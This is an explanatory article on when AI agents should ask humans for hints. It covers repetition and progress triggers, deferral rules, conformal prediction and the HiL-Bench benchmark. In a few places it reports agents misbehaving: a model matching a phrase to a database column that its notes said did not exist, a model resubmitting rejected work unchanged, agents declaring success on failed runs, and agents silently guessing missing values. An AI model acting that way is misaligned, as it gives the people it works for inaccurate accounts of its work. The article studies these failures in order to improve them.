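# When an AI system should ask a human for hints: triggers, kinds of feedback and their reliability

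## What it means for an AI system to ask for a hint

An AI system asks for a hint when it pauses a task, asks a person a question and uses the reply to continue. These systems are mostly agents. An agent is a language model (a program that produces text) that works through a task in steps. It calls tools such as a file search or a database, reads the results and chooses the next step. A hint is information a person gives during the task to help the system towards the answer. It can be as little as "that is wrong" or as much as the full correction.

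*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) traces the idea to Horvitz, who proposed in 1999 that software should weigh when to act and when to involve its user. *Improving Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment by Interacting with Agents* (Mehta, Teruel and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version with a language model, in which an agent placed blocks in a Minecraft-like world on a person's instructions. The person could say how many blocks to place, or that "2 blocks are wrong", without solving the task. The agent could also ask for help. A second model guessed what help the person might give, and when one of its guesses greatly changed the agent's plan, the program treated the change as a sign of confusion and asked about that point.

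Asking does not always help, because the person may be busy, not know the answer or give a wrong one, and the system may ignore a good reply. The main question is when asking makes the system more accurate than continuing alone.

### The loop

A language model by itself only produces text. A harness is the ordinary program around it that runs the model's tool calls, keeps its history and can interrupt it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model its instructions and the history so far, and the model either requests a tool call or writes a message to the user. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the history and queries the model again. A message to the user ends the turn, and is usually an answer but can also be a question.

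Asking for a hint adds a few stages to this cycle. The agent makes an attempt, and something checks it. If the result meets a condition, called the trigger, the system stops and asks a person for a hint. The person replies, the agent revises the attempt, and then it either stops or asks again.

In one task from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), the agent must write a database query that counts "quick" pit stops, but nothing defines how short a quick stop is. Suppose the database lists each stop's duration in seconds, and the analyst who wants the number counts anything under 23 seconds as quick.

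The agent reads the layout of the database, finds the duration column and drafts a query (the attempt). It then compares the draft with the request (the check). The column exists, but none of the request, the column descriptions or the notes on business terms contains the cut-off for a quick pit stop. This missing value is the trigger for asking; Trinh and colleagues call such a gap a blocker. The agent asks, "Below how many seconds does a pit stop count as quick?" The analyst answers "23", and the agent puts the number into the query and runs it. The task is then done unless another gap turns up, as usually happens in this benchmark. Each task has three to five blockers, and the agent discovers most of them only as it explores, so a single round of questions at the start is not enough.

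The check can also come from outside, when a test fails or a reviewer rejects the answer. In that case the trigger may be that the agent is stuck, meaning it repeats a failed answer or action, or takes many steps without measurable progress. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, built a harness that counts how often the agent has taken the same action in the same observed situation and steps in on the third try. The helper is a larger language model rather than a person, but the arrangement is the same: the helper takes at most two actions, and then the original model regains control.

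The pit-stop task commonly goes wrong in two ways. In the first, the agent guesses 25 seconds because that looks reasonable, the query runs without an error, and the analyst receives a plausible answer to a different question. Trinh and colleagues found a cruder case in the records of GPT-5.4, which matched the phrase "stable economic conditions" to a database column although it had notes stating that no such column existed. In the second, a reviewer rejects the query and the agent resubmits it unchanged. GPT-5.3-Codex did this several times in a row in the benchmark's software tasks, after a prompt to reconsider.

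These failures need different triggers. Any harness that compares each submission with the previous one can detect a resubmission. When the agent guesses, it repeats nothing and no error appears, so only a check for missing information could catch the guess.

The harness also determines how a question reaches the person. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a harness that pauses the run when the model asks a question, then returns the person's reply to the model as if it were the result of a tool call. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and harness together. If an agent never asks, the model may be overlooking gaps, or the harness may not give it a convenient way to ask.

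The person in such tests is often a simulated user, a language model that plays the person's part. This makes it possible to run hundreds of tasks cheaply and under the same conditions. The simulated user in HiL-Bench is deliberately narrow. It compares the agent's question with a list of the task's blockers, returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them, and otherwise returns "irrelevant question". Real people give vaguer answers and are sometimes wrong.

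### Four requests that are easy to confuse

An agent can turn to a person for several reasons, and only some of them concern information.

| Request | In the pit-stop task | What the person supplies | Who finishes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | "The reviewer rejected my count. Where is the mistake?" | Information that leads towards the answer | The agent |
| Clarifying question | "Below how many seconds is a stop quick?" | What the user wants | The agent |
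| Approval | "May I run this on the live database?" | Permission, or a refusal | The agent, if the person agrees |
| Full deferral | "Please decide which stops to count." | The decision itself | The person |

A hint can be hard to distinguish from the answer to a clarifying question. "23 seconds" clarifies what the analyst meant and also supplies the information that makes the query correct. The two differ mostly in timing and subject. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates clarification, which fills gaps in the input before the agent commits itself, from feedback, which corrects what the agent has already produced. Both leave the work with the agent, and both are the subject here. The paper's third channel, control, covers approving, vetoing and taking over actions. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sorts human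 involvement similarly, into information, feedback and control.

Asking for approval is different, because an agent can have every fact it needs and still lack permission. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, contrasts "May I permanently delete this file?" with a question about which of two files of the same name the user means. When agents in that study stopped to ask, they always received the reply "yes, go ahead". This resolved 97.5% of simple requests for permission but worked far less reliably where the agent had mixed permission with something else, as one would expect, since "yes" doesn't identify which file the user means. Even people find the categories hard to distinguish. Pochampally's three annotators agreed better on whether the agent should act at all than on which of the four responses it should give (0.54 against 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is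 chance).

Research on full deferral is known as learning to defer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes systems that either make a prediction automatically or delegate the decision to a human expert. Asking for a hint is a partial form of deferral, and it is harder to assess. When a system hands over the whole decision, the accuracy on that case is the expert's accuracy. After a hint, the agent still has to finish the task, so the result depends on both the person's mistakes and the agent's.

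### Why thinking again is often not enough

Instead of asking for a hint, an AI system can try again without using a human's time, and sometimes this works well. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revisit their own answers without outside feedback. On problems that asked for true-or-false values satisfying a list of logical constraints, the second pass removed about 66% of the errors on average. Such answers are hard to find but easy to check, so a model can detect a violated constraint when it rechecks its answer.

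When answers are harder to check, reconsidering them helps less or not at all. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, which left it slightly less accurate than before. Other models improved on the same questions, so reconsidering can help there, but not reliably.

An agent can't work out the pit-stop threshold by reasoning, which is a worse problem than an answer that is hard to check. The analyst has 23 in mind, and reasoning about pit stops won't show that it is better than 25. The agent can search first, since the definition may be in an old report. In Wang and colleagues' model of the problem, the agent doesn't know whether the records contain the missing fact, and each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Eventually, the agent's only remaining option is to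 ask the person.

Trinh and colleagues designed their whole benchmark around facts of this kind, keeping a task only if reference models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking. Because they selected tasks this way, the benchmark shows that such tasks can be built but gives little evidence of how common they are in ordinary work. It does separate the ability to solve a task from the judgement to ask. Four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks when given every missing fact, but none reached 40% when they had to decide for themselves when to ask.

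Another problem with retrying after a failure is that the model may repeat the call that failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured this in six small language models. Normally the harness writes a failed tool call and its error message into the history to get the model to try something else. Instead, this record raised the probability of the failed call, among four candidate actions, from 0.06 to 0.54. The presence of the failed call in the history, where the model tends to copy it, accounted for 83% of the effect, and the error message did little to counteract this. Wiping the failure from the history was even worse, multiplying exact repeats by 2.6, because the same model in the same situation tends to produce the same action.

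These models are tiny by current standards (the largest has 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the size of the effect may not carry over to large ones. Gumaan's more general practical conclusion is that the history must change after a failure, and that the change must not be the failed action itself. The harness can make such a change without a person. When it replaced the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong, 76% of the effect disappeared. But the description can only contain information the harness already has. For the pit-stop query, it would tell the agent that the count was rejected but could not supply the correct count of 23.

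### What decides whether asking pays

How a hint affects accuracy depends on how often the system is wrong when it asks, how often the reply is right, and how often the system uses the reply. Whether a gain in accuracy justifies asking depends on how disruptive the interruption is.

If the agent has already found the 23-second rule in an old report, asking the analyst can confirm the answer or make it worse, but cannot improve it. A good trigger therefore prompts the agent to ask mostly when it would otherwise fail.

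The quality of the reply depends on the person giving it. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that escalation does not work if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to answer. For example, an analyst who has just inherited the racing data may well make up a threshold. Research on when to ask often leaves this out. Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct, and the simulated user in HiL-Bench gives only correct answers. Both choices make sense for studying the decision to ask, but the results are likely to overstate the value of asking.

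A correct reply doesn't help if the agent misreads it or leaves the query unchanged. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about instructions in general, and adds that the user needs a way to verify what the agent has understood. In the pit-stop task, the agent could provide this simply by showing the cut-off next to the count.

Wang and colleagues divide the burden of an interruption into three parts: the disturbance of the notification, the time the person spends answering, and the delay to the task. The delay depends partly on what else the agent can do in the meantime. While the question about quick stops is pending, the agent can still write the rest of the query, and an agent with plenty of such work may do better to ask early. The person's time is harder to save, particularly when several agents share one person and each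 question holds up the others.

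## Triggers based on repeated answers and lack of progress

The easiest signs of trouble to detect are in the history the harness already keeps. An ordinary program can count that an agent has made the same failed call three times, or taken fifty steps without completing anything, and it doesn't need to understand the task to do so. These counts show that the agent is stuck but not why, and interrupting a person only makes sense if the agent lacks something a person can supply.

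### How a harness detects a repeat

Suppose the reviewer has rejected the pit-stop count and the agent keeps running the same database query. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes how OpenDev, an open-source command-line coding agent, detects such a loop.

The harness computes a fingerprint for each tool call, a short code based on the tool's name and its arguments (here, the text of the query). Identical calls get the same fingerprint, and changing a single character changes it. The harness keeps the 20 most recent fingerprints and counts how often each occurs. When one occurs three times, the harness skips the call and adds a warning to the model's history to try a different approach. If the model makes the same call again after the warning, the harness stops and asks the user: "Agent is repeating the same action. Allow / Break?" Choosing "Allow" lets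 the call through once, while "Break" adds some guidance to the history and restarts the loop.

In the pit-stop task, the agent might run the query, read the column descriptions, run the query again, list the tables and then try the query a third time. The third attempt triggers the warning, and a fourth pauses the program and triggers the question to the user. Bui added the pause because a model can ignore a warning in its history but can't continue once the program has halted.

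*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter rule that counts only consecutive identical calls. The harness reminds the model to change its approach after five such calls, ends the run after eight that fail, and never contacts a person.

The two rules make different mistakes. If the agent alternates between the query and the column descriptions, it never makes the same call twice in a row, so Fan and colleagues' rule never fires, while OpenDev's window contains three identical calls by the fifth call. But programmers normally run a test, edit the code and run the same test again. OpenDev's rule wrongly flags this as a loop after two edits, while the stricter rule correctly doesn't fire. It is unclear which rule works better in practice. Fan and colleagues kept their detector on in all 176 settings they compared, so its contribution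 can't be determined from their results.

Exact matching works poorly for agents that operate a desktop through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, since two clicks a few pixels apart usually hit the same button. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) therefore reacts when the agent's proposed action resembles at least two of its last five. Clicks match if they are of the same type and land close together. Typed text must match exactly, because typing a different word into the same box is a different action. A separate rule detects cycles of two to four actions.

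These rules flag some harmless repetition, so the system then prompts the model to judge whether it is stuck. The prompt omits the rule's evidence to avoid biasing the answer. If the model confirms the loop, the system generates four possible next actions, discards those that would continue the loop and carries out one of the others, again without involving a person.

A harness can also compare the agent's reasoning, the text it writes before each action. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report on agent tests run jointly by government AI institutes from several countries. In cybersecurity puzzles, they labelled reasoning as stagnant when two consecutive steps had a Jaccard similarity above 75%. Applied to words, this measure divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number that occur in either:

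J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"The count is wrong, so I will check the duration column again" and the same sentence with "once more" instead of "again" share 10 of their 13 distinct words (77%), so the detector counts them as a repeat.

Seah and colleagues applied two tests to finished transcripts from two models. The similarity test flagged 55.3% of the first model's attempts and 3.6% of the second's. A test for exact repeats (the same call on three or more consecutive turns) flagged 28.9% and 12.4%. By these measures, the first model mostly restated its plans, while the second more often repeated actions without restating its reasoning. A threshold tuned on one model may therefore be useless for another. If the similarity test had been used as a live trigger for calling a person, it would have interrupted more than half of the first model's attempts.

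| Detector | What counts as a repeat | Threshold | Response | Calls a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bui | Same tool and arguments | 3 among the last 20 calls | Warning, then a pause if the call recurs | Yes, after the warning |
| Fan and colleagues | Same tool and arguments, in a row | 5 calls, or 8 if they fail | Reminder at 5, end of the run at 8 | No |
| Lee and Choi | Similar action | The new action and 2 of the last 5 | Model confirms, system picks another action | No |
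| Seah and colleagues | Similar wording in consecutive reasoning steps | Above 75% | Label on the finished transcript | No |

Of these detectors, only OpenDev's prompts a person, and it prompts for a decision rather than a hint. Users can volunteer information by messaging the agent while it works, but "Allow / Break?" doesn't request any. A request for a hint would read more like "The reviewer has rejected this count three times. Which stops should it include?" The harness can write the first sentence from its own records, but the model has to write the question because it depends on the task.

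### What a nudge can fix

Most of these systems first try a nudge, an automatic message telling the model to do something else. A nudge takes no human time, so a person should be needed only when it fails.

*RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) used a repeated-call trigger in an agent that runs a 16-step genetic analysis. When the agent repeated an identical call, the harness sent it an instruction to stop using tools and write its summary. This ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases, but the step succeeded in only 8 of those 12.

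Some of the repetition in that system had a harmless cause, as the agent had finished without recognising it. In six cases the model used all 200 of its allowed tool calls on work whose output files were already complete. A program detected this by inspecting the files, without human help. A harness should run such a check before it calls a person, because if the work is done, a person could only confirm that.

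Nudges did much worse on desktop tasks. Lee and Choi tested a version of their system that described the loop to the model and told it to change its approach. The model then repeated the exact same action in 61.5% of cases, and the share of tasks completed rose only from 35.3% to 37.0%. Their full system, which also checks whether the agent is stopping too early, completed 38.8%.

The difference probably arose because any model can summarize what it has done, but finding another way to change a setting takes information that a message like "try something else" doesn't supply. Sampling several actions sometimes produces an alternative. When Lee and Choi's system drew four candidates in a loop, all four differed in 47.7% of cases, but in 83.9% of cases they were all the same type of action, such as clicks in different places. If the solution requires a menu that the model never proposes, more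 samples are unlikely to help, whereas a person who knows the program could name the menu in a few words.

Even with the model's confirmation, Lee and Choi's loop recovery started on 26.6% of all steps. A system can generate extra candidates that often, but nobody would answer questions at that rate. A trigger that works well for automatic recovery therefore needs a further condition before the system asks a person, such as a second repeat after the recovery has failed.

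### Counting steps without progress

An agent can also be stuck without repeating anything, for example if it opens a different file at every step and gets no closer to the answer. A progress trigger counts the steps since the last measurable gain, whatever the agent did in them. The harness must track a quantity that rises only when the task advances, such as the number of tests passed. Each rise resets the counter to zero, every other step adds one, and the system asks for help when the counter reaches its limit.

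Games suit triggers based on lack of progress because their designers know which events move the player forward. VisEscape, a benchmark built on virtual escape rooms, gives the agent a hint after 30 steps without progress. FlashAdventure, which uses adventure games, sets the threshold at 100 steps in one of its games. In EscapeBench, another escape-room benchmark, the hint names the next place to go and the action to take there.

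An agent given a hint as full as EscapeBench's only has to carry out an instruction, not work out where to go or which object to use. Finishing the game with such help is weak evidence that the agent could solve the puzzles, and the number of hints it needed is a better measure. The result also applies poorly to ordinary work, where the person replying rarely knows the next correct action.

The right limit on idle steps depends on how long a task normally takes. Lee and Choi gave their desktop agents 50 or 100 steps per task. A limit of 30 idle steps would use up 60% of a 50-step run, and a limit of 100 would be too late for either length. Records of earlier runs can help to set the limit, because failed runs tend to be much longer than successful ones. In Seah and colleagues' cybersecurity puzzles, failed runs averaged 133 messages and successful ones 28. A run that has gone well past the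 usual length of a success is probably stuck, although the task may just be hard and need more time.

Few tasks outside games come with a progress counter. As a substitute, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, trained a small classifier to estimate from an agent's latest reasoning and actions whether it is stuck. A stronger language model had also labelled 91% of the stretches the classifier flagged as stuck, and the classifier flagged 92% of all the stretches the stronger model had labelled that way. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they don't show how often a person would have said the agent needed help.

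When the classifier fires, a larger model takes over for the next step. A second monitor detects when the agent seems to have completed part of the task, and the larger model then checks the work so far. With both monitors, a small agent that completed 43.3% of desktop tasks alone reached 58.2%, close to the larger model's 60.1% when working alone. Wei and colleagues also tried calling the larger model every three, five or seven steps, and the best schedule reached 55.1%. The gap was wider on web tasks, which are shorter, where scheduled calls reached 52.5% and the monitors reached 58.8%.

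So the timing of help matters, at least when the helper is a capable model that can act for itself. But the larger model carried out about 40% of the steps in the desktop runs, which is far more help than a person could give. A person's hints would have to be effective with only a handful of interruptions.

### Why models repeat themselves

Part of the answer is that small models become more likely to write a failed call again once it is in their history, as Gumaan found. In each test, Gumaan froze an agent just before a particular wrong call and measured how likely the model was to write it, then added the call and its error message to the history and measured again. The call was never a model's most likely output before the failure, but afterwards the models reproduced it exactly in 19% of cases.

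The six models behind this average differed widely. The three SmolLM2 models repeated the failed call in 43%, 41% and 27% of cases, a fourth model did so in 3%, and the other two never did. The failed call became more probable in all six models, but it became the most likely output in only some of them.

To separate copying from the effect of the error message, Gumaan split the change into two parts. One version of the history contained the failed call followed by a neutral reply, "Call recorded." The rise in probability from this version measures copying, because the model has seen the call but not learned that it failed. Replacing the neutral reply with the real error message then shows what the meaning of the error adds. On a logarithmic scale the two parts add up:

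total change = effect of copying + effect of meaning

For the smallest model, with 135 million parameters, copying contributed 21.7 nats and meaning 2.2, for a total of 23.9. Each nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The 83% share for copying given earlier covers all the models.

If the models had used the error message as designers intend, the meaning term would have been large and negative. For tool calls it was slightly positive, perhaps because an error message has to mention the tool and the argument again. For program repair it was slightly negative, so the error message did make the models less likely to repeat the faulty code, but copying had a much larger effect.

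Compared with one failure, a second failure of the same call also made the model more likely to write it again, by 3.3 nats, and a third by 4.0. For models like these, a harness that waits for eight identical failures lets another repeat become steadily more likely. An error message that quoted the failed call also made a repeat more likely, so the wording of warnings, and perhaps of hints, matters.

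Blocking repeated failures did not help the agent complete more tasks. Gumaan let one of the models, with half a billion parameters, work freely on 24 office tasks. With no intervention, 31% of its failed actions were exact copies of earlier failures. An instruction not to repeat failed calls did not clearly change this rate, though the agent completed more tasks, for reasons the study could not identify. Preventing the model from writing the failed text again cut the rate to 8%. This freed steps for other actions, but the agent still completed 42% of the tasks, the same share as with no intervention.

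The effect may shrink with size, since the larger model in each family was less affected. A line drawn through all six results would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan does not use it as a forecast. Large models still repeat themselves. GPT-5.3-Codex resubmitted rejected work unchanged, and some large models repeat an answer even after a person has corrected it. It is not known whether copying is the cause in these models.

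Repetition can also have causes other than copying. The small model repeated itself even when the harness had removed the failed call from the history, but the request and tool descriptions that had led to the mistake were still there. Similarly, an agent with no source for the pit-stop cut-off may arrive at 25 seconds on every fresh attempt.

### Two meanings of a repeated answer

A repeated answer is a reason to ask for help if a check has already rejected it. Otherwise, repetition can count in the answer's favour. A common way to check a language model is to ask it the same question several times, without showing it its other attempts, and to trust an answer more if the model keeps giving it.

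Agreement among separate, unchecked attempts shows that the model gives that answer consistently. This is some evidence that the answer is correct, since a model that knows the answer will usually give it each time. But the attempts all come from the same model reading the same request, so they share its mistakes. Five fresh runs of the pit-stop task might all choose 25 seconds, and their agreement would provide no information about what the analyst meant.

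Lee and Choi's results show that agreement among repeated samples can be weak evidence of success. When their agent declared a task finished, the system drew four more samples and accepted the declaration only if all of them agreed. This check was used in 269 tasks, of which the agent eventually completed 132, or 49%. The samples agreed in all 132 of those tasks, but also in 101 of the 137 that failed. The success rate among the 233 tasks with unanimous samples was therefore 57%, and agreement multiplied the odds of success by only about 1.4. Agreement may be more informative for questions with short factual answers than for the state of a desktop.

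When a model repeats an answer that a reliable check has rejected, the answer is still wrong, however confident the model is in it. The rejection did not change the model's output, so another attempt under the same conditions will probably fail too, and this is when a hint is most useful.

The attempts are also no longer independent at this point. The earlier answer is in the history, where the model can copy it, so repeating it is almost no evidence that it is correct. A harness therefore has to record, for each answer, whether the model could see its earlier attempts and whether a check had rejected the answer. Only a repeat of a rejected answer should count towards the trigger. If the harness counts all identical answers, it will trigger a request for help when five fresh attempts agree on a correct answer.

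### Misses and false alarms

Checking for exact fingerprint matches misses repeated calls that differ only in a detail. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran the same test eight times within nine steps, each time with a different filter or keyword search on the output. The study detected such repeats by ignoring options that affect only how the output is displayed. It also explains that a repeat can be reasonable if the first run cut off the error message, since running the test again may recover it. Rerunning the test without changing the code is a clearer sign of trouble when the agent already has a readable result.

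Similarity measures catch small changes of wording but miss real paraphrases. "Something is off with the total. Let me look at how long each stop lasted" describes the same plan as the earlier sentence about checking the duration column, yet the two share only 8% of their words. The measures can just as easily rate two different steps as near repeats. "I will run the query with a cut-off of 25 seconds" and the same sentence with 23 have a similarity of 83%, although changing 25 to 23 is the whole solution.

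OpenDev's harness also misses long cycles. It triggers when the same call appears three times among the last 20, so it can only detect cycles of up to nine calls. An agent that repeatedly goes through the same ten files in order never triggers it. A longer window would catch this but would also flag more harmless repeats.

The hardest failure to detect is slow drift, where each action is new and looks sensible but the agent has left the task the user set. For example, it may open the wrong page early on and then fill in every form there correctly. Wei and colleagues found that many failed runs ended with the agent declaring success, which a repetition counter would not detect. Their milestone monitor is meant to catch such cases, but recognising that part of a task is complete proved harder than recognising a loop. The milestone monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that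 were correct with the share of events found, was 62%, against 91.5% for the stuck monitor.

Variety in an agent's actions doesn't prove that it is making progress either. When Seah and colleagues raised the randomness of one model's output, the number of distinct tool calls rose by about 142%, while its average score fell by 39%. Most repetition tests would not flag an agent like that, even though it needs help.

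False alarms come mainly from work that is supposed to repeat. An agent waiting for a long computation has to make the same call repeatedly to check whether it has finished. OpenDev's "Allow" option covers this case, but it permits only one further call before detection resumes, so the same question can come up again during a long wait. Lee and Choi measured the effect of reacting too early. Their smaller model completed 34.8% of tasks with a threshold of three similar actions and 33.0% with a threshold of two, barely above the 32.8% it completed with no detector. Raising the threshold to four or five made little difference.

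Adding the agent's situation to the fingerprint removes some of these errors. Seah and colleagues give the example of an agent that typed "HEAD NORTH" three times in a row. The agent was stuck if it was facing a wall, but making progress if each command led to a new room. Yu and colleagues' harness would separate these cases because it counts a repeat only when the same action occurs in the same observed situation. It would not help with the long computation, where the reply stays "still running" until the end. For that, the harness needs either a list of calls that are allowed to repeat or a time limit.

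Sometimes the agent is stuck because of a fault in the task. In one of the cybersecurity puzzles, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when the actual file was "encrypt.py", and 4 of 10 attempts failed because of it. An agent that repeatedly tries to open the missing file has good reason to ask a person, because more reasoning about the puzzle won't fix the instructions, while a person can correct the name at once.

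The check that rejected the answer may also be wrong. Suppose the agent has found the 23-second rule and counted correctly, but the reviewer is comparing the result with an outdated report. When the agent submits the same count again, every detector described here flags it as a loop, and an automatic nudge steers the agent away from the right answer. Asking the reviewer still helps if the question includes the evidence: "I counted stops under 23 seconds, as the definition says. Which stops do you think are wrong?" The reviewer can then find the mistake in the old report, which they couldn't do from a prompt that only asks "Allow / Break?"

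## Triggers based on uncertainty or missing information

A trigger that counts repeats or idle steps does not fire when an agent guesses 25 seconds for the pit-stop query. To catch the guess, the system has to either detect that a fact is missing or estimate in advance whether the agent is likely to be wrong and whether a person would do better.

### The deferral rule

Research on learning to defer offers an exact rule for choosing between a model and a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, considered a model that can either classify a case or pass it to an expert. They proved that the pair makes the fewest errors if the model passes on a case x whenever

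P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | x)

Both probabilities concern the case at hand, so an expert who is better on average should still not receive every case. Asking also has a cost, c(x), which Mozannar and Sontag add to the expert's expected error. Answering alone then has an expected cost of 1 − P(model is right), and asking has an expected cost of 1 − P(expert is right) + c(x). Asking is worthwhile when

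P(expert is right | x) − c(x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | x)

The penalty for asking, c, is in the same units as errors, so c = 0.1 treats ten questions as being as bad as one wrong answer. How to value a person's time is a separate problem. Suppose the analyst gives the right cut-off 95% of the time and the agent's guess has a 30% chance of being right. After subtracting 0.1, asking scores 0.85 and guessing scores 0.30, so the agent should ask. If the agent has found the 23-second rule in a recent report and is 90% likely to be right, it should continue alone, even though the analyst would be slightly more reliable. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends the rule to several experts by following whoever is most likely to be right, including the model.

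The system has to estimate these probabilities. The expert's is often harder to estimate because the expert may have information that the model lacks, as the analyst does here. Mozannar and Sontag train the model on records of the expert's past decisions, and they show why it helps to train the model and the deferral rule together. In their example, the expert is perfect on one group of cases, and a simple model can handle only the other group. A model trained on all cases is fitted to both groups and may perform poorly on each, and comparing its confidence with the expert's afterwards does not fix this. However, few people will retrain a large language model to suit one analyst, so a harness usually has to work with separate estimates.

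The rule was made for full deferral. For a hint, the right comparison is between the agent's accuracy with and without it. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of support as the probability that the agent would be wrong alone but right with help. It proves that, for any limit on how often the agent misses useful help, asking whenever this value exceeds a threshold minimizes the number of requests. A very unsure agent can therefore have no reason to ask if the person is unlikely to know either.

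For questions with a right answer, the definition gives a score of zero to both a hint that changes nothing and a hint that turns a right answer into a wrong one. If the helper is unreliable, a trigger would also have to subtract the risk that a hint makes a right answer wrong.

### Why raw confidence makes a poor trigger

The simplest trigger of this kind fires when the model's confidence in its answer falls below a fixed level, such as 80%. It works as intended only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are right. If a model reports 90% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time, the trigger never fires on them, although the deferral rule favours asking the analyst by 0.85 to 0.60. If the model is underconfident, the trigger fires unnecessarily on correct answers.

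The relation between a model's confidence and the usefulness of help can change from task to task, so raising the confidence threshold may not fix overconfidence as it would if the model were equally overconfident everywhere. Kiyani and colleagues tested this with three language models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and competition mathematics. They adjusted each trigger so that it missed useful help as often as the model did when deciding for itself, then compared how many requests each trigger produced. With the small model Qwen-2.5-7B, a confidence threshold triggered fewer requests than the model's own decisions did on household planning but far more on questions about tables.

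Kiyani and colleagues got steadier results from a trigger that learned from earlier requests which kinds of task had benefited from help. In all 12 combinations of task and model, it asked for help less often than the model did when deciding for itself. However, the trigger must occasionally ask even when it predicts no benefit, because otherwise it can't learn where that prediction is wrong. These extra requests are a small burden when the help comes from a database or a stronger model, as it did in some of these tests, but with a person, each one is an interruption that will probably be unnecessary.

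### Conformal prediction

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) found a way to set a threshold that does not require calibrated confidence. They used a language model to plan robots' actions. In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

The model lists four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then chooses one of the five by its letter, and the program treats the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. The program keeps every option above a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks the person to choose.

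The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that checks how much confidence the model gave to the right option in past cases. It needs N past scenarios in which people have marked the right option. Each scenario gets a score of one minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means that the model thought the right option unlikely. For a target error rate ε, the program sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

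k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is q, an option survives when its confidence is at least 1 − q.

With 19 past scenarios and an error target of 10%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.7, options with a confidence of at least 0.3 remain. If the model gives 0.48 to the plastic bowl, 0.37 to the metal bowl and 0.15 to an unlisted action, both bowls remain and the robot asks which one the person means. With confidences of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl would remain and the robot would go ahead without asking.

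The 10% target holds if the new scenario is of the same kind as the 19 old ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 positions among theirs, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest old score. Whenever that happens, the right option is kept. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score a whole sequence by the step where the model had least confidence in the right action, and apply the resulting threshold at every step.

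This argument doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate, but inaccurate confidence leads to more questions. On the kitchen tasks, GPT-3.5 tended to favour the last two answer letters whatever the options were. The method still met its 85% success target for plans, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM-2L.

Even with the better model, the robots needed a lot of help. When sorting toy food, the robot completed 74% of trials, close to the 75% target and up from 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps, compared with 72% for a simpler method that added up raw confidences, but still asked at least once in 92% of trials.

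The guarantee assumes that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the old ones, and that the person picks the right option whenever the robot offers it. It also assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. Even then, the guarantee applies only on average, so the robot can fail much more than 10% of the time on one type of instruction. An office agent would often violate the first assumption, since each new client or project changes the mix of tasks, and an analyst who gives the wrong cut-off would violate the second.

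The program also makes the model list alternatives before every action. An agent working on a database makes dozens of small choices, and it may set a cut-off of 25 seconds without considering any other value. A confidence threshold doesn't help in that case.

### HiL-Bench: noticing what is missing

HiL-Bench, which Trinh and colleagues released in April 2026, measures whether agents notice such points by themselves. It contains 300 tasks, half software changes and half database queries, with 1,131 blockers in total. About 42% of the blockers are missing information, such as the cut-off for a quick pit stop. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one to select "countries in the Middle East", which users define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, as when a request for statistics on schools in northern California names schools in the south.

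Trinh and colleagues removed Claude Opus 4.6's access to the database, leaving it only the task description and the tool for asking questions, to check that agents have to discover the blockers during the work. Its blocker recall, the share of blockers that its questions resolved, fell from 61% to 11%.

The language model Llama-3.3-70B simulates the human. Measured against human judgements, 97% of the matches it made between questions and blockers were correct, and it found 91% of the matches it should have made. It is stricter than most colleagues would be, because it resolves at most one blocker per question and rejects questions that are too broad. For example, an agent that asks for the cut-off and the racing season in one question gets only one of them.

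An agent could resolve every blocker by asking about everything, so the benchmark also measures question precision, the share of questions that concern a real blocker. Its main score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

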